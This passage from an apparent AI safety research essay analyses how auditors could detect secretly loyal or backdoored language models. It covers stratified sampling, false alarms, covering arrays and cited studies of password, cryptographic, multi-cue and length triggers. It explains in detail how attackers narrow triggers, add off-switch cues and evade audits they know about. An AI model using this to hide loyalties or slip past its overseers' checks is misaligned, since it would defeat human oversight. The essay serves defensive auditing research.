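*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured both outcomes in another kind of audit. A client pays an outside company to fine-tune a model, and the auditor repeats selected training steps to check that the company did the work as agreed. Xia and colleagues rank the steps by how unusual the company's reported measurements look, then draw part of the sample from the most suspicious steps and the rest at random from the others.

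Xia and colleagues compared their method with uniform sampling, giving each enough checks for at least a 90% chance of selecting a tampered step. When the tampering changed the learning rate, their method cut the median audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. When the company had skipped updates and none of the skipped steps ranked as suspicious, the audit took 38% longer than with uniform sampling. They calculated the number of checks knowing which steps they had tampered with, so a real auditor could not tell in advance which result to expect. They also warn that in a small audit, rounding can reduce the random part of the sample to zero. The ministry's auditors should therefore set aside a fixed number of runs for the catch-all stratum, rather than whatever is left over.

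*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for checking whether researchers at an AI company understand the work that AI does for them. Auditors would choose most projects for their importance, novelty or signs of trouble, and pick the rest at random or by stratified sampling across teams to follow trends. Signs of trouble matter most when failures are rare, because auditors would take too long to find a failure by picking projects at random.

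Financial auditors have formal standards for such choices. The Irish accounting regulator's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (IAASA, 2022) explains that auditors often stratify accounts by monetary value to direct more effort to the larger items. In its example, 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value. Auditors can also sample individual units of money instead of invoices, then examine the invoice containing each selected unit. An invoice for €1 million is then a thousand times as likely to be selected as one for €1,000. By analogy, a decision about a gas contract would get more tests than a reply to a letter because more money depends on it.

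Some items are too important to sample. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator of company auditors, directs auditors to examine every item for which they could not justify the risk of missing something, such as one that could by itself contain an unacceptably large error. Auditors of an AI model could likewise read all of the model's work on the few decisions that shape everything after them, such as which saved version of a model to build on.

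Financial auditors may also pick out suspicious or unusual items to test, but a companion standard, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, forbids them from projecting the results onto the whole population. Under IAASA's standard, results from a stratum similarly apply only to the items in it. If the ministry's auditors found nothing in the 100 high-priority cells, they could report only that those cells showed no sign of a hidden loyalty, not that the model had none.

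### False alarms across many cells

An audit with 1,000 cells will raise false alarms even if each test is very good. If a clean cell has a 1% chance of looking disloyal, the audit will flag about ten cells by mistake. If the ministry's model really is loyal to the exporting state, and the audit catches this in one cell, that cell will be one of about 11 on the auditors' list. With 80,000 cells, the audit will flag about 800 by mistake.

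A 1% false-alarm rate per cell is also hard to achieve. If one suspicious run is enough to flag a cell, the grader (usually another AI model) must wrongly flag fewer than one clean run in 2,000. Lamerton and Roger's grader flagged 106 responses in one set of tests, and they found by hand that only 71 of the flags were correct.

If a grader wrongly flags 1% of runs, each clean cell has an 18% chance of at least one false flag in 20 runs, and about 180 of the 1,000 cells will look suspicious. Requiring two flagged runs per cell reduces this to about 17 cells, but it would also miss more real loyalties. A loyalty that appears in 3% of runs has a 46% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs, but only a 12% chance of appearing at least twice.

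Auditors can avoid much of this trade-off by testing in two stages. They use a lenient rule for the first sweep, then retest the flagged cells with new tasks and matched controls. The tasks have to be new because the auditors chose these cells for their bad results, some of which were due to chance. If the first sweep flags 11 cells, and each gets 200 new runs for its principal and 200 for each of four controls, the second stage takes 11,000 runs. Adding the 20,000 runs from the first sweep brings the total to 31,000, less than a third of the 100,000 needed to run controls in every cell.

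The second stage would easily confirm a loyalty that appears in 40% of runs, since about 80 of the 200 would show it. A loyalty that appears in 3% of runs would be harder to confirm. With a grader that wrongly flags 1% of runs, the auditors would see about eight flags for the principal and two for each control, which is suggestive, but they might need still more runs to confirm it. The second stage also can't detect a loyalty in a cell that the first stage wrongly passed as clean.

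The pattern of flags can also suggest their cause. If the model looks disloyal in many situations that involve the same principal, it may well be loyal to that principal. If it looks disloyal in the same situation regardless of who benefits, the cause is more likely the test or some general habit of the model. IAASA similarly advises financial auditors to investigate the cause of every deviation they find. If several deviations have something in common, such as a location or a product line, auditors may decide to examine everything else that shares it.

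The PCAOB treats false alarms mainly as an efficiency problem, because further checks will ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion. That seems reasonable for ten flagged cells, but with 800 the auditors may run out of money or patience before they find the real loyalty. A leaked false alarm about a minister or a chief executive could also do harm.

### The limit that coverage sets

The analogy with financial auditing is limited because nobody has a complete list of the situations in which a model might favour someone. A company's accounts list its transactions, and IAASA requires auditors who sample them to obtain evidence that the list is complete. As PCAOB points out, auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, they might check that each delivery in the company's shipping documents has a matching sale. The nearest equivalent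 for a model is logs of how people really use it. Auditors can use these logs to find a kind of work that nobody thought to list, but only after someone has used the model for it.

An invoice also has its value printed on it, whereas auditors of a model have to guess what a situation is worth to a principal. And selecting an invoice doesn't change it, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The missing list is still the most important difference, because no number of tests can remove the limit it puts on the whole audit.

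Let *c* be the *coverage* of the audit, meaning the probability that the loyalty's real target lies in a stratum the auditors listed. Let *d* be the chance that they detect the loyalty if it does, and *u* the chance that the catch-all stratum reveals it if it doesn't. The target is either on the list or off it, so if the model has a hidden loyalty, the chance of detecting it is

*c* × *d* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

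If the ministry's auditors have 60% coverage, the first term can't exceed 60%, however many tests they run inside the list. With the division of runs in the table above, *d* is 72% for a loyalty that appears at a 3% rate, and the first term is 43%. Doubling the runs in every listed cell would raise the first term to 50%. Raising coverage to 75% would bring it to 54% if *d* stayed at 72%. But the new cells would need their own runs, so the auditors would have to increase the budget or accept a lower *d*.

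The catch-all stratum can add detections only among the 40% of loyalties that the list misses. It adds two percentage points if it catches one in twenty of them and 20 if it catches half, which is more than the auditors could gain by any amount of further testing inside the list.

Suppose the auditors began with a 10% suspicion that the model had a hidden loyalty of this kind. Ignoring the catch-all stratum, a clean audit with a 43% chance of detection should lower the suspicion to about 5.9%. Perfect tests in every listed cell would lower it to 4.3%. Both results improve on the random sample of 10,000 transcripts, which lowered it only to 9.1%, but they depend on a coverage of 60% that the auditors can't measure directly. To estimate coverage, the auditors could ask a second team to plant loyalties in test models and count how many targets fell on the list. The estimate would be too high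 if both teams thought of the same threats.

Pruning the 600 low-priority cells, which hold 10% of the probability on the list, would also lower coverage from 60% to 54%. The auditors could raise it again by defining the remaining cells more broadly, for instance by testing all advice about energy instead of only briefings on gas supply. But a smaller share of the tasks in each cell would then meet the activation condition, so each run would be less likely to reveal the loyalty. At the extreme, a single stratum containing every situation would have complete coverage, and sampling from it at random would be the same as not stratifying.

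## The case that trigger situations cannot be listed

Thinking of more targets improves an audit's coverage only if auditors can work out the right ones. They can use a threat model to identify which decisions are worth corrupting, but not what other conditions must hold before the AI corrupts one, because the attacker can choose those conditions freely.

### Passwords and judgment

A password trigger can be any string. Suppose the attacker picks 12 characters at random from the 26 letters and ten digits. There are 36^12 possibilities, or about 4.7 quintillion, and auditors who tried a million a second would need about 150,000 years to try them all. A million-character document contains about a million overlapping 12-character strings, so testing many strings at once would still take more than four trillion such documents. Auditors also can't work out the string from what the principal wants,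 because a random string has nothing to do with it.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's January 2026 note on data poisoning, calls password-triggered loyalties "very hard for audits to catch". He suggests defenders may not need to find the password. They could train ten passwords of their own into the model, then train them out and hope that the attacker's password stops working too. This is an untested idea for an experiment. Even if it worked, the defenders would not learn whether the model had been loyal to anyone.

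The triggers of a judgment-based loyalty are hard to list for a different reason. Kwon argues that no fixed rule connects inputs to disloyal acts. In the earlier calculation, the model acts disloyally when it estimates that the gain *g* exceeds the expected loss from exposure *dL*. Its estimates can depend on facts that have little to do with the task. For example, a model with access to the energy ministry's calendar might score gas tenders unfairly only in weeks when the second reviewer is on holiday. An auditor who reran the same tender without the calendar would see fair scoring.

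### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that in some cases auditors have no practical way to find a trigger without trying every string, given standard assumptions in cryptography. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The firm plants a backdoor, then sells customers a service that changes a few insignificant digits of their applications so that the model always approves them. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a random sample of applications, but the sample is very unlikely to include an altered one.

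One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The firm adds a signature check to the model, and the check treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor activates, and otherwise the model behaves exactly as it did before.

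An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two versions of the model differ. This holds even if the auditor can read the model's weights, although the weights might reveal that the model contains a signature check. Each application also needs its own signature, so intercepting one doesn't help the auditor produce another. The proof works for any training method and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them.

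Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that is hidden from auditors who have both the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient test can then distinguish the result from a clean model, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe. But this proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer of random features. Developers of language models start from random weights and then train them extensively, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

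Both proofs assume that the attacker trains the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who teaches the trigger only through the labels on poisoned examples gets no such protection. If training on those examples teaches the model a rule for recognising the trigger, then anyone with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and get a working copy of that rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model cannot learn it either, and the attack fails.

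Kaneko tested this on four open language models with secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule concerned one position, the attacker's models applied it with 86–94% accuracy, and a defender with the same number of examples recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, both sides did no better than chance on new lists.

This is less useful to an auditor than it sounds, because the defender started with labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko also tried to extract examples from the backdoored model itself, using triggers that required between one and ten strings to appear together. For one or two strings, the extracted examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. For ten, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The extraction method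 searched for inputs that would produce a fixed phrase the defender already knew, and a model with a hidden loyalty may have no such phrase.

Whether a password can have cryptographic protection therefore depends on the attacker's access. An outsider who slips labelled examples into the training data can plant a password but can't protect it cryptographically that way. An insider who can edit the weights might be able to add that protection. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models.

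### Attackers who know the tests

The 43% chance of detection calculated for the ministry's audit depends on the attacker not having seen the tests. If the attacker has a copy and keeps adjusting the model until it passes, the chance of catching it with the listed tests falls towards zero, and the auditors can rely only on the catch-all stratum.

Davidson proposes experiments to measure how much such knowledge helps. A "blue team" of defenders commits to a set of audits and data filters, and a "red team" of attackers tries to get a loyalty past them. If the red team fails, the researchers gradually give it more power, such as repeated attempts against the same audit or access to the half-trained model's weights. Once the red team succeeds, it must commit to its method, and the blue team can adapt. The goal is to find defences that also work against attacks the blue team hasn't seen. Forethought's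 note leaves open whether a red team that knows the auditing techniques could reliably avoid detection.

Davidson suggests that if repeated attempts turn out to help attackers a lot, AI companies should "silo" some details of their audits, restricting them to a few people. He also suggests letting the blue team move last, after the attacker can no longer change the model.

Secrecy would protect some parts of an audit better than others. An attacker can guess that the ministry's auditors will test gas contracts, but not how they will word each task. If the auditors write 10,000 tasks and pick 2,000 at random after the model is finished, an attacker who knows only the general plan can't prepare for the specific tasks. But if the suspects include a company's executives, the company would have to keep the tests secret from its own leaders.

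An attacker who avoids the situations on the auditors' list also loses valuable targets. A model that never favours the exporting state in gas contracts or energy briefings is of little use to that state. The attacker usually does better to keep those targets and add a condition that the tests don't meet.

Banerjee and Aarne describe this plan in a variant of their scenario about a subverted coding agent. The Chinese operatives worry that a backdoor triggered by American-looking code would be too "trigger-happy" and that the developer would notice it in internal tests. They therefore require a second cue, such as the name of a particular company or a government-related string that doesn't occur in the developer's tests. The backdoor then stays inactive until the agent starts work for the intended victim.

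### Counting combinations of cues

Researchers have built triggers that require several conditions at once. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, trained a language model to misbehave only if its input contained a particular marker and was also long enough. At first the model tended to respond to the marker even in short inputs, but after the researchers adjusted the training, it reliably required both conditions. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, built triggers for models that control robot arms. Their most complex trigger combined the arm's position, the camera image and the wording of the instruction. It produced the harmful movement in 63–71% of tests that met all three conditions.

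Suppose the ministry's auditors describe each situation by 30 yes-or-no cues, such as whether the document names the exporting state, whether the reader is a minister and whether the model can send email. These cues give 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible situations. Testing each one once would take more than 50,000 times the auditors' budget of 20,000 runs.

A trigger is likely to depend on only some of the 30 cues. There are 4,060 ways to choose three cues and eight ways to set each choice of three as present or absent, which makes 32,480 conditions. With ten cues, there are about 31 billion. If a trigger can require each cue to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, there are 3^30 conditions in total, or about 206 trillion.

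The auditors need far fewer tests than there are conditions, because every test meets many conditions at once. A test that sets all 30 cues meets 4,060 of the three-cue conditions and about 30 million of the ten-cue conditions. If the auditors set every cue by tossing a coin, each test has a one-in-eight chance of meeting any given three-cue condition, and 23 tests give a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. For a given ten-cue condition, the same chance takes 3,067 tests, which is a lot of work but far less than running 31 billion tests.

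### Covering many combinations with few tests

Auditors who want certainty rather than a 95% chance can use a *covering array*, a set of tests in which every possible combination of settings for any *t* cues appears at least once. An example from the *Combinatorial Security Testing Course* covers every pair of three yes-or-no inputs in four tests, while testing all combinations of the three would take eight. With cues from the ministry's audit, the tests would look like this.

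| Test | Names the exporting state | Reader is a minister | Decision is urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no across the four rows. A trigger that requires both the exporting state's name and an urgent decision would therefore fire in test 3, and one that requires the name without urgency would fire in test 4.

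The saving grows quickly with the number of cues. According to Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, the smallest number of tests that covers all pairs of *k* yes-or-no cues is the smallest *n* for which

C(*n* − 1, ⌈*n*/2⌉) ≥ *k*

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the brackets round up. For 30 cues the answer is 8, since C(7, 4) is 35 while C(6, 4) is only 15. Beyond pairs, the smallest possible size is generally unknown, as NIST, the US standards agency, points out. But researchers have published many arrays that are small enough to use.

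Engineers have used covering arrays against hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits. Like a backdoored AI model, an altered chip works normally until a particular pattern appears in its inputs. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic* (2016), Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos tested an encryption chip using covering arrays for 128 yes-or-no inputs.

| Inputs that the trigger uses | Patterns to cover | Tests needed |
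|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,512 | 11 |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 37 |
| 4 | 171 million | 112 |
| 6 | 347 billion | 720 |
| 8 | 366 trillion | 17,544 |

The 17,544 tests activated every eight-input Trojan for which Voyiatzis and colleagues report results, at least 43 times each. The set of 720 tests also activated all of them, although it is guaranteed to cover only six-input patterns. *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (Kampel, Kitsos and Simos, 2022) presents a related method that, under certain assumptions, is guaranteed to locate every Trojan triggered by a pattern of current inputs up to a chosen length.

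In Voyiatzis and colleagues' comparison, random test sets activated the Trojans about as often as covering arrays of the same size. The random sets covered 94.9% of the two-input patterns and 99.998% of the six-input ones. The main advantage of a covering array is that it guarantees full coverage, which matters because an attacker who knew the random tests could choose one of the patterns they missed.

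An array for 128 cues also works for 30, because the ministry's auditors can ignore the extra columns. They could cover every three-cue condition with at most 37 tests. Repeating those tests in each of their 1,000 cells would take 37,000 runs, less than twice their budget. To cover every ten-cue condition, they would need at least 1,024 tests, since ten cues can be set in 1,024 ways. About 25,000 would be enough, because a random set of that size misses fewer than one ten-cue condition on average, so some set of that size must miss none. The auditors could therefore cover ten-cue triggers in a few important cells, but not in all 1,000.

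The same lower bound explains why covering arrays don't work against passwords. A random 12-character string contains as much information as about 62 yes-or-no cues, all of which must be right. Covering every combination of 62 cues takes at least 2^62 tests, again several quintillion.

### What covering arrays miss

Covering arrays find hardware Trojans partly because chip testers can easily recognise a failure. Voyiatzis and colleagues compare the chip's output with that of a trusted program, and any difference reveals a Trojan. Auditors of a language model have no trusted version to compare it with, so they have to judge whether a briefing it writes is slanted. The chip also misbehaves every time its trigger pattern appears, whereas a model with a hidden loyalty may act in only some of the cases that meet its condition. Auditors then have to repeat the whole set of tests, because meeting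 the condition once is not enough.

The sizes in the table also depend on how many inputs the attacker uses. Lawrence and colleagues cite evidence that most software errors involve only a few parameters, but those errors are accidents, and an attacker can choose to use more. Voyiatzis and colleagues have a better reason to expect short triggers in chips, since a long trigger needs extra circuitry that ordinary checks would reveal. Language models have no obvious equivalent to this constraint. Kaneko implanted triggers that required ten strings, although triggers with more strings needed more training examples.

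A more serious problem is that auditors can vary only the cues they have listed, and missing even one of a trigger's cues removes the guarantee, however good the array is. If each cue in a trigger independently has an 80% chance of being among the auditors' 30, they will have listed every cue of a three-cue trigger 51% of the time, but every cue of a ten-cue trigger only 11% of the time.

Wen and colleagues describe a backdoor triggered by input length, a cue that defenders had overlooked. Most existing defences look for suspicious words or phrases, so they aren't designed to detect it. One defence did detect the backdoor in some cases, but only by accident. It adds unrelated text to each input, which happened to make some inputs long enough to activate the trigger. Wen and colleagues stress that length triggers are easy to test for once defenders think of length. That is true of almost any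 cue, but auditors have to think of the cue first. The accidental success suggests that auditors should also vary their tests in ways that no threat model calls for.

The order of events can also be a cue. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) notes that some Trojans activate only after a long sequence of events, which ordinary tests may never produce. An AI agent that works on a project for weeks also sees events in sequence. Three different cues from a set of 30 can appear in 24,360 different sequences, and an array that sets all the cues at once doesn't vary their order.

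Tests must also be realistic, which limits how many cues the auditors can combine. If a trigger requires only that certain cues be present, one test with all 30 covers every combination of them. But a briefing that mentions every rival exporter, three ministers, a lawsuit, an election and a pipeline explosion would look like a test, so a model with good judgment would behave well. Some cues also exclude one another. For example, a reader can't be both a minister and an anonymous member of the public.

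Some triggers require several cues to be present at once. The next table gives a lower bound on the number of tests auditors need to cover every such combination of cues. Each figure is the number of combinations divided by the number that fit into one test, so auditors may need more tests than the table shows.

| Cues that fit into one realistic test | Tests for all three-cue combinations | Tests for all ten-cue combinations |
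|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | at least 4 | at least 163 |
| 10 | at least 34 | about 30 million |

If a realistic briefing has room for only ten cues, each test covers just one ten-cue combination, so auditors gain nothing from packing cues together. For three-cue combinations, this limit adds a few dozen tests at most. Auditors can therefore keep tests realistic and still search thoroughly for triggers with few cues, but not for those with many.

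A trigger may also require a cue to be absent. Syeda and Elmahallawy trained their robot models so that a particular instruction switches the backdoor off. When given that instruction, the model with the three-part trigger never made the harmful movement and behaved normally in 91–93% of tests, even though the arm position and camera image still matched the trigger. A single test containing every cue would miss such a backdoor, because it would also include the instruction that switches it off.

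A covering array can test the absence of a cue as easily as its presence, as long as the cue is on the auditors' list. But every test might contain an unnoticed cue that keeps the loyalty inactive. For example, all the ministry's test documents might come from the same template, or carry dates from before the audit began. The auditors could then run the full array for ten cues without ever creating the conditions under which the model would act on its loyalty.

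### The price of a narrow trigger

Each condition an attacker adds makes the loyalty harder to find but also makes the loyalty act less often. Suppose the ministry's model writes 1,000 briefings a year that the exporting state would like to influence, and each condition is met independently in one briefing in five. A trigger with three conditions would fire about eight times a year, while one with ten would fire about once in 10,000 years.

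Attackers can avoid this by choosing cues that occur together in the victim's work. The ministry's letterhead, its file numbers and the names of its senior staff might appear in nearly every briefing it produces and in none of the developer's tests. The developer's auditors would then be unlikely to activate the trigger, but the ministry could meet all of the trigger's conditions, without knowing what they are, by testing the model on its own real files. Auditors who work for the customer therefore have an advantage that the developer's auditors can match only if customers share their documents.

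Broad triggers can also activate without any help from the attacker. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was a long conversation. The model attempted a harmful action in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and in 78% of those with 700 or more. A victim could activate this trigger just by continuing to talk, but an auditor could do the same. They also tried a trigger that required one exact length, which they consider best suited to an attacker who can write the input.

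The exact trigger was also more fragile. When Wen and colleagues added 100 normal examples that met the trigger condition to the training data, the exact trigger's success rate fell to 78%, while the broad one still worked 95% of the time. A very narrow trigger may avoid this problem, since few normal examples will match it by chance. But if some do, ordinary training may weaken the backdoor before it is used.

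A password almost never appears by chance, so someone has to deliver it. Banerjee and Aarne suppose that Chinese intelligence has insiders at tens or hundreds of Western companies and agencies who could slip a passphrase into the right files. Every delivery puts an insider at risk and leaves the string somewhere an investigator might find it. Kaneko's result suggests that investigators who collect enough examples could learn to recognise even a trigger that takes many forms, unless it is cryptographic.

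But one delivery may be enough. Davidson describes a scenario in which an insider puts the password into a company's code or into the standing instructions its AI models receive. Each copy of the model that sees the password passes it on to other copies, until most copies serve the attacker. The password then appears in many transcripts, which gives monitors more chances to notice it, but the attacker also gains control of models that might otherwise report it.

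In the earlier inequality, *N*(*g* − *dL*) > *C*, a narrower trigger lowers *N*, the number of times the model acts, and paying people to deliver a password raises *C*. This is a serious problem for a company that wants thousands of small favours, such as recommendations of its brand, but it matters much less to a principal who wants one very valuable decision. The exporting state needs its trigger to fire only once, and may not need an insider to deliver it. If the state's gas company bids for the contract, the model will read the bid anyway, and a reference number in the footer could serve as the password.

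## Beneficiaries who are not on the list

Auditors will probably test a tender that names a gas company owned by a state on their list, but they have no reason to test one that names a small trading firm nobody at the ministry has heard of. The case for listing targets therefore depends on how complete a list of principals can be.

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee counts people with power or with access to training systems as potential principals, 25 of them high-priority and up to 2,000 low-priority. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* likewise describes a principal as an actor with the resources and motivation to compromise a model. But a beneficiary needs neither resources nor motivation if somebody else implants the loyalty. An engineer at an AI company could make its model favour his sister's consulting firm, and she might never find out. Banerjee's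 2,000 would include the engineer, but no list would include the firm.

### Which situations stay foreseeable without the name

An obscure organisation often has the same interests as a famous one. A small gas trader gains from the same tenders as a national gas company, so the ministry's tests of bid scoring would cover the right decision even if they didn't name the trader. Other interests are harder to guess. A firm that owns land along one possible pipeline route gains if the model recommends that route, but the briefing may not mention the firm.

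If a listed principal acts through an intermediary, such as a trading firm that the exporting state secretly owns, auditors can foresee the situations about as well as before, because the state's interests still determine them. But if the attacker taught the model to favour the firm itself, tests that name the state could all find nothing. If the model is loyal to the state, it has to learn that the state owns the firm before it can help the firm. Auditors could test for this loyalty by submitting the same bid from an invented company, owned by the exporting state in one version and by a pension fund in another.

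Some evidence suggests that a model's preferences can follow such connections. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models associated the companies that trained them with "Good" more strongly than they did other companies. False cues about a model's identity reversed the preference, which seemed to transfer even to an entity the model could have had no earlier association with. The effect was similar for chief executives, but their fame seemed to limit how far the preferences shifted. A model might therefore develop a preference for an obscure intermediary more easily than for a famous one. However, these experiments measured word associations, and the connection was to the model itself, so they only suggest what a loyal model would do with a bid.

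A model could also be loyal to an office rather than to the person who holds it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives the US presidency as an example. Offices are fairly easy to audit because laws set out their powers, and auditors can write tests about budgets or appointments without knowing who will hold the post. To distinguish the two loyalties, auditors can write some tests in which an invented person holds the office and others in which the real holder is a private citizen. Without such tests, the loyalties might look identical until the holder left office or someone disputed who had the right to it.

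Auditors can foresee least when the model serves anyone who presents a certain sign, such as a password. Forethought's note on data poisoning describes a password that removes the model's safeguards and makes it follow whatever instructions come next. Whoever has the password can sell or lose it, so the model may end up serving someone the attacker never met. That person also chooses the task afterwards, so auditors can't list either the beneficiary or the situation in advance. Davidson considers this much less worrying than a password that triggers a full secret loyalty, but possibly much harder to defend against.

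The beneficiary might not be human. Banerjee and Aarne's table of possible attackers includes a misaligned AI with direct access to training systems. If that AI made other models loyal to itself, a list of officials and executives would not include it, but its interests would be fairly easy to guess. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers who caught it to retrain, modify or decommission it, so auditors could test how a model advises on those decisions.

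### How much a model needs to learn about its principal

A reader of Kwon's post argued that an attacker could make a model loyal to an obscure principal without adding a lot of training data about that principal, which investigators might find. If a developer's instructions told a model that it was secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party, the reader wrote, the model's existing knowledge would cover what the party wants and how a secret supporter would behave. It would also cover enough about far more obscure organisations, because language models retain an enormous amount of trivia. Auditors couldn't treat that knowledge as a warning sign, since innocent models have it too. The reader made an exception for an invented union of pipefitters in North Birmingham, whose wishes would be harder for a model to predict.

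Kwon conceded that a capable model doesn't need to learn who the principal is or what it wants, but said it is hard to get the model to pursue those interests reliably in new situations. Kwon thought this may take much more data than training a simple trigger. The reader expected a fairly small amount to be enough for almost any moderately well-known organisation. Neither offered an experiment that settles this, and the test models described so far serve famous principals. The AuditBench model in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* favours Russia, and an earlier write-up by Lamerton and Roger names their principal as the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

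Kwon's difficulty applies to both famous and obscure principals, so it does little to shorten the list. Many commercial loyalties require even less knowledge than the reader assumed, because a model can tell from any bid that the bidder wants to win. Only a principal with unusual aims and no public record would need its aims explained in the training data, where investigators could find the explanation. An attacker would do better with an organisation too obscure for the auditors' list but familiar enough for the model to recognise.

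### When a loyalty spills over to similar figures

Auditors may not need the exact name of a model's principal if the model also acts for people who resemble that principal. Lamerton and Roger compared two models with 7 billion weights each. They trained one only on examples of loyal behaviour, and the other also on counter-examples in which the model refused because the user's views were not extreme or because the user supported a different politician.

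| Result in test conversations | Without counter-examples | With counter-examples |
|---|---|---|
| Acted for the principal when the activation condition held | 77% | 69.5% |
| Did not act when the condition was absent | 78% | 98.5% |
| Did not act for a different politician (*principal selectivity*) | 81% | 100% |

Without counter-examples, the model acted for the wrong politician in 19 of 100 conversations. The 100 conversations involved eight politicians, and nine of the 19 cases came from 17 conversations about one of them. The rates for the other seven ranged from zero to 25%, but their order is uncertain because each had between four and 23 conversations. Lamerton and Roger found that the model acted most readily for politicians from a political cluster similar to the principal's, and concluded that it had learned loyalty to a category.

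The model also encouraged 39 of 100 users who held extreme views against its principal. It had apparently learned to respond to extreme talk about that politician, whichever side the user took. An auditor looking only for favouritism might dismiss this result, although it helps identify the principal.

The figure of 19 is probably too high. An AI judge classified the conversations, and when Lamerton and Roger checked ten of its positive verdicts about wrong politicians by hand, they agreed with seven. At that rate, the true number would be about 13, and principal selectivity would be about 87%. With only ten checks, though, a standard confidence interval for the true number runs from about 8 to 17. Judge error is less of a concern for the model with counter-examples, since the judge made no mistakes in the 20 negative verdicts they checked. Even so, zero cases in 100 conversations is compatible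 with a true rate of nearly 4%.

Suppose the energy ministry's model is loyal to a politician who is not on the auditors' list but resembles one who is. If the model also acts for the listed politician in 53% of conversations that meet the activation condition, the rate for the top politician in the experiment, 20 such conversations will almost certainly reveal the loyalty. At 7%, the second-lowest rate among the eight politicians, the chance of detection is 77%. These figures assume that every test conversation meets the condition. If each has only a one in 20 chance of meeting it, the chance of detection at the 53% rate falls to about 42%.

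Auditors who find such a case could repeat the test with similar figures to search for the name that produces the behaviour most often. Their list might then need only a few politicians from each political family, instead of every politician an attacker might choose.

A careful attacker can remove this trail with counter-examples, and seems to lose little by doing so. The difference between activation rates of 77% and 69.5% could be due to chance, and a data filter is unlikely to flag examples of a model refusing to help extremists. But the attacker has to anticipate which similar figures auditors might try. Lamerton and Roger's test conversations used new kinds of users and writing styles, so their result may not extend to politicians missing from the counter-examples.

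Spillover may also shrink as models improve. In the Lamerton and Roger write-up, which used different test conversations, the 7-billion-weight model with counter-examples still acted for other politicians 6% of the time, while a 32-billion-weight model never did.

### Recognising the principal

A loyal model needs to recognise its principal, so auditors can test it by imitating possible principals. The essay on schemer motivations suggests making the same harmful request, realistically worded, in the name of each candidate and checking whether the model complies more often for one of them. Auditors with deeper access could also try to convince the model that it is dealing with its principal, for instance by training it on invented documents or editing its written reasoning.

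These methods work best when auditors already have a candidate to imitate. Without one, their chances depend on how the model recognises its principal. They can copy the title and letterhead of a public office, but they can't guess a random password. To imitate a writing style, they would need samples of the right person's writing. If the model instead checks identity by asking questions only its principal could answer, auditors could notice the odd questions without suspecting anyone in particular.

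Auditors can learn more from how the model recognises its principal when that principal is a beneficiary who gives no orders. To favour a bidder, the model must be able to identify that bidder from the documents, usually by name. The ministry's register of suppliers can therefore serve as a list of possible beneficiaries, so auditors don't need a threat model to draw one up. The register would include the small gas trader, and the sister's consulting firm if that firm had ever bid for work. It might not include the landowner, whom the model can help by recommending a route.

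### Swapping many names through one decision

Auditors could give a model the same decision for every name on the register. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) used this approach to look for ordinary bias in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They tested 16 models in three languages on 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, and collected about 1.9 billion data points.

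For each task, they had an AI model write about 1,000 sentences with a blank for the name. Each sentence contained enough evidence to settle the answer whoever the name belonged to. One described an ambitious policy plan whose funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification, so a model should judge the actor not credible whether it is Sweden or Algeria. If *s* is the model's score for one name in one sentence, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all names in that sentence, the bias towards that name is

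*δ* = (*s* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

They then averaged *δ* over all the sentences. A secretly favoured company that no auditor suspected could appear as an outlier, with an average far above those of similar companies.

The ministry could do this for a few decisions, since one run for each of the 3,000 suppliers on its register would use 3,000 of its 20,000 runs. But Elbouanani and colleagues calculated their scores from the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer, which is hard to do with long briefings. If auditors instead ran each name 20 times, a single decision would take 60,000 runs.

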